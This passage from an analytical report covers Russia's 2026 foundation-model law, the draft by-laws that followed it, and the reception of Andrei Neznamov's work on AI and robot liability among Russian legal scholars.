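For a time Russia seemed to be heading towards the EU's approach. Public discussion of a draft law, "On Regulating AI Systems in Russia", began in February 2025. Its drafters proposed to classify AI systems by risk, ban those with unacceptable risk, require labels and make operators of high-risk systems insure their liability. Neznamov and colleagues describe the draft as a comprehensive framework but do not reconcile it with their claim that Russia had chosen a different path.

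The draft did not become law in that form. A new bill appeared in March 2026 and at first covered the whole AI market, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary. The president's council on civil legislation objected that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code. The drafters then removed the ban on cross-border AI services and the liability provisions, among other provisions, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a note from another law firm. The State Duma passed the shortened bill on 8 July 2026, and President Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ.

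The law applies only to large foundation models, which have at least one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), can do many different tasks and can serve as a basis for other software. It does not cover specialised systems such as computer vision and recommendation algorithms, and it probably would not cover the delivery robot in the earlier example. Size is a poor guide to harm. For example, the law covers a large chatbot that writes birthday greetings but not a small program that ranks job applicants.

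Even among large models, the main safety duties apply only to developers of "sovereign" and "national" models. Sovereign models must be Russian at every stage of development, while national models may include foreign open-source components. Both need a developer under Russian control and data centres in Russia, and both must comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Their developers must secure the model, set rules for operating it and keep technical documentation. A developer who seeks neither status avoids most of these duties, even if the model is dangerous. In return for meeting them, developers of sovereign and national models can receive state support and train on lawfully obtained or openly available copyrighted works without the owners' consent.

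Most of these provisions take effect on 1 March 2027, and the authorities have not yet set penalties, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The Duma's chairman, Vyacheslav Volodin, called the act a framework law and promised that parliament would return to its main provisions before the end of the year, according to the State Duma's report on the vote. Sukharev and Minbaleev wanted roughly this form, a short law with by-laws to follow, but for a much broader subject.

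Neznamov anticipated part of this outcome in his 2019 article, where he wrote that the Strategy's principles would influence later legislation. One of them, technological sovereignty, included a preference for Russian AI and has become the core of the 2026 law. Transparency, another of the principles, included making AI's results explainable, but it has had much less effect. Large platforms must let users label AI-generated content, but users are not required to label it.

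On 27 November 2026 the digital ministry released a package of draft by-laws, which are not yet binding, for public discussion. According to Life.ru's *Минцифры определило требования к ИИ-моделям* (2026) ("The digital ministry has set requirements for AI models"), a company that wants national status would have to remain able to change its model's key characteristics by itself. Developers could train on state data, except personal data and legally protected secrets, and could request datasets that do not yet exist. An expert told the radio station Business FM that the bureaucracy could slow Russian models down.

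The government has not yet decided who must use these models. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, wants to make sovereign and national models compulsory, with some exceptions, in education, health care, public administration and critical information infrastructure. An organisation using a sovereign model could run an open foreign one alongside it, which would let officials compare the results. Large companies have pointed out that free open models are sometimes better than Russian ones, as SecurityLab reported in *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026) ("Compulsory Russian AI").

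The EU's high-risk rules cover many uses in the same four fields and require providers to show that their systems are accurate and that people can oversee them. Under Shadayev's proposal, the main criteria would be who built the model and where it keeps its data. These matter for national security, but a hospital could not use them to judge whether the model gives safe advice. The proposal would also guarantee customers for the few Russian companies able to build such models, and Neznamov's employer, Sberbank, could well be one of them.

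## How have Russian legal scholars used and disputed his work?

Russian legal scholars who cite Neznamov mostly quote him with approval on general points or simply list one of his books, judging by three articles from 2020, 2021 and 2025. None of the three argues against him by name, but the sample is small and critics may have published elsewhere. One of these scholars, Ildar Begishev, reaches conclusions about liability that conflict with Neznamov's but does not point out the conflict.

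None of these scholars lists the Model Convention among their references. They also make little use of his surveys of foreign law, although he put most of his early effort into them.

### Insurance for robots

Begishev, a legal scholar in Kazan, uses Neznamov's work the most. In *Пределы уголовно-правового регулирования робототехники* ("The limits of criminal law regulation of robotics", 2021), he asks where civil liability for harm by robots ends and criminal liability begins. His main criteria are how dangerous the act is to society and how much damage it causes. He twice quotes Smith and Neznamov's 2019 article on liability.

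According to the first quotation, civil liability is meant to compensate the victim for the whole loss, but a contract or a general legal rule can limit the payment. Begishev writes that one cannot disagree with this, which is true because the quotation only describes how the law works.

Begishev does more with the second quotation, in which Smith and Neznamov suggested that wider insurance could make robots safer as well as compensate victims. If insurers charge more for riskier robots, manufacturers, owners and users have a financial reason to take care. Begishev applies this idea to a problem in Russian criminal law, which punishes individuals but not companies. When a machine at a concrete plant in the Lipetsk region crushed a worker in 2019, investigators could prosecute the shop foreman, who had not fenced off the machine and had sent the worker into its operating area. But if software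 fails and no individual has broken a rule, there may be nobody to prosecute.

A 2018 government resolution on driverless car trials already required owners to insure their liability for 10 million roubles per vehicle. Begishev proposed extending compulsory insurance to all semi-controlled and autonomous civilian robots. Parliament's 2024 law is narrower, requiring insurance only within experimental legal regimes. Begishev also describes a Utah law that makes the owner of a delivery robot liable for any damage it does and requires the owner to carry at least $100,000 of insurance. A rule like that would help the pedestrian with the broken wrist in the earlier example, even if the company was using the robot in its ordinary business.

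However, a fixed sum of cover only ensures money for the victim. The incentive Smith and Neznamov described depends on premiums that reflect risk, and Begishev does not discuss how insurers would set them. Insurance also does not punish anyone, so it cannot replace the criminal liability of companies.

### Whether existing law is enough

Smith and Neznamov expected existing law to adapt rather than fail. Begishev concludes that the present rules on compensation are unsatisfactory, partly because they ignore how autonomous a robot is and because civil law has no way to hold the developers of a robot's software liable. He points to the 2018 resolution, which made the vehicle's owner liable for accidents during the trials unless another road user was at fault, but did not address developers' liability.

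The gap is narrower than Begishev suggests. He applies article 1095 of the Civil Code, the no-fault rule on defective goods, to the 2016 crash that killed Joshua Brown, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a lorry from the sky. A carmaker that writes its own software is therefore already liable to consumers. The gap mainly concerns separate software firms and robots that businesses buy.

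Begishev also goes further than Smith and Neznamov, who thought it only conceivable that some robots would count as sources of increased danger. He thinks robots undoubtedly pose increased danger, but he is inconsistent about which ones count as sources of it. In one passage he includes only robots that a person can at least partly control, but elsewhere, including in his conclusion, he also includes fully autonomous ones. Under the narrower definition, but not the broader one, the pedestrian would lose her best claim if the delivery robot was fully autonomous, even though the company had chosen to send out a machine that nobody could control.

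The sharpest disagreement is over what developers should foresee. Begishev considers the Autopilot developers guilty of criminal negligence in the Brown case because, he argues, they should have anticipated all possible risks and warned drivers about them. He infers that they were careless from their failure to do so. Smith and Neznamov described a hard case in which a careful manufacturer's testing still misses the one condition that makes its car swerve. Under Begishev's standard, that manufacturer's engineers could face prosecution.

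Smith and Neznamov have the stronger argument. No developer can anticipate every risk, and the law can compensate a victim without holding anyone criminally liable. Begishev's account of the crash also weakens his accusation, since he reports that the developers expected drivers to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel. He accepts that a driver who knew this and stopped paying attention would be responsible.

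### General remarks from the Atlas

The *Global Atlas* compares AI regulation in 31 jurisdictions and could be a useful source for drafting an international law on AI. *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies* (Tereschenko and Tokolov, 2025) discusses one such draft, a model law for the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Model laws are non-binding templates that national parliaments can copy. Tereschenko works at a legal research institute under the Russian government, and Tokolov at the government's Financial University.

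They quote the Atlas twice, both times from page 3. The first quotation says that AI is becoming a major factor in every country's digital economy. The second says that nearly every national AI strategy discusses balanced regulation, which should protect people's rights without obstructing technology. For the laws of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, they cite the legislation itself. Begishev's two quotations also come from a single page of a 22-page article, so these scholars seem to have wanted a convenient formulation more than a detailed argument or a comparison of countries.

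The remark about balance is too general to support any particular kind of regulation, since both a defender of the EU AI Act and someone who preferred voluntary codes could accept it. Tereschenko and Tokolov want comprehensive regulation alongside self-regulation. They call the EU Act's approaches undoubtedly useful for the model law, whose draft also sorts AI systems into four risk levels. Neznamov, by contrast, wrote approvingly later that year that Russia was not following the EU's path.

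They present the first quotation as "rightly stated in the doctrine" ("doctrine" is the usual Russian term for scholarly opinion) and do not mention that the book's editor works for Sberbank. A few pages later they write that Sberbank was appointed to lead AI development when the National AI Strategy was approved. Mentioning the editor's link to Sberbank would have helped readers judge a call for unobstructed technological development.

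Russian legal scholars use the work of Viktor Naumov, Neznamov's co-author on the Model Convention, quite differently from Neznamov's. They cite Naumov, among others, for a proposed right to refuse digital technologies, which the law does not yet contain. Other lawyers can develop or oppose this specific proposal.

Tereschenko and Tokolov criticise the draft model law for giving researchers, producers, developers and funders the same list of duties, including maximum security and continuous risk management. An investor cannot carry out most of these duties, so Tereschenko and Tokolov want the law to assign each one to a particular party. They do not mention the Model Convention, but their criticism also applies to its Article 28, which does not say which of a robot's makers must do what.

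### The Strategy's definition of AI abroad

Neznamov may have had more influence through the National AI Strategy, which he helped to draft, than through his own publications. Although he had stressed that the Strategy's definition of AI was not meant for universal use, Uzbekistan's AI strategy of October 2024 defines AI in almost the same words, so the Russian text is the likely source. Tereschenko and Tokolov quote the Uzbek definition without discussing where it came from.

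They also report a similar definition in a model law on digital health care that the Commonwealth's Interparliamentary Assembly adopted in April 2023. The model law is closer to what Neznamov warned against, because parliaments may copy it into binding statutes. Requiring results comparable with a human's does little harm in a strategy, but in a health statute, a literal reading could exclude a diagnostic program that performs much worse than doctors, which is the kind patients would most need protection from.

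### Legal personality and liability at the 2024 conference

Neznamov moderated the plenary session of the Higher School of Economics conference on AI and law in October 2024. Bogdanovskaya and colleagues' report on the conference mentions no other role for him, so it is evidence of his colleagues' views rather than his own contribution. In the report, no speaker on legal personality and liability wanted to make AI a legal person now.

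D. A. Kazantsev, from a company in the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, came closest to the position of Smith and Neznamov. He argued that the people and companies who control an AI system, such as its developers, owners and users, must be held responsible for the harm it causes. Lawyers still have to work out how to divide responsibility among them, but he thought additions to existing civil law would almost certainly be enough. He also wanted lawyers to prepare for new legal persons with "non-human consciousness". Consciousness does not obviously matter here, since companies are legal persons without it.

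Yuri Baturin proposed dropping the question of whether AI can have rights of its own. He would treat a person and an AI system as a pair with coordinated roles, like players in a team or dancers in a ballet. The AI would have "role duties", and its human operator would exercise any rights the AI had. Lawyers would then develop standards for cooperation between the two. This could work for a surgeon using a robot, where each has a fairly clear task. It helps less with the delivery robot, which may have no operator at the moment of the accident, and it does not determine whether the developer or the delivery company should pay the pedestrian.

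Other speakers took up narrower questions. O. A. Stepanov wanted AI to have the status of a technical assistant in Russian courts and rejected the idea that it could be an independent party in a trial. A. N. Izotova used different legal systems' liability rules for automated vehicles to examine who should pay for harm caused by AI more generally. F. M. Fazilov, from Tashkent, said that civil law already had relevant rules but criminal law did not, and asked whether developers, operators or the companies that own AI should be criminally liable. Begishev had worked on much the same problem three years earlier.

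The civil law session ended in broad agreement that private law should focus on how people use AI's decisions and products rather than on defining AI. This fits well with the roles in Smith and Neznamov's sample scheme, although Bogdanovskaya and colleagues do not report that anyone mentioned the pair's article.

### Russian scholarship since 2019

In 2019, Neznamov complained that Russian legal scholars had hardly studied the regulation of AI. He blamed the novelty of the subject and hoped that the National AI Strategy would attract as many of them as possible to it.

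His complaint was overstated even then, since the reference lists of the articles from 2020 and 2021 contain at least a dozen Russian works on robots or AI published between 2017 and 2019, not counting his own. These works include a doctoral dissertation on the legal personality of AI in intellectual property law, as well as articles on criminal liability and on accidents with automated vehicles.

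Neznamov's claim that most legal publications dealt with isolated problems was better supported. Tikhomirov and Nanba (2020) made the same criticism the following year in *Роботизация: динамика правового регулирования* ("Robotization: Dynamics of legal regulation"), writing that scholars were studying separate aspects of robotization, often without reference to one another, and had not produced a unified picture. In 2021, Begishev wrote that researchers on compensation for harm by robots were asking questions more than answering them.

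Tikhomirov and Nanba cite *Regulation of Robotics*, which Neznamov edited, as one of two examples of Russian legal research on the subject; the other is a book they edited themselves. They give no page number and take no specific claim from his book. They cite the original documents when discussing South Korea's law on intelligent robots and the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics, and their reference list does not include *New Laws of Robotics*, his survey of foreign rules.

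The literature has grown since then, but the Strategy probably accounts for little of the growth, because the EU AI Act and the spread of generative AI would have drawn lawyers to the subject anyway.

Citation counts could give a broader picture of Neznamov's influence, but they need checking because his name is not always given correctly or consistently. Begishev's text gives his initials as "A. B.", although the reference list has them right. Tereschenko and Tokolov call him A. V. Neznamov in a sentence but list the editor of the Atlas as "Neznamov V.", and the English reference list in Tikhomirov and Nanba's article changes Andrei to "Andrew". An index that matches names automatically could miss some of these citations, and could also credit him with the work of Aleksandr Neznamov, another legal scholar who appears to share the initials A. V.
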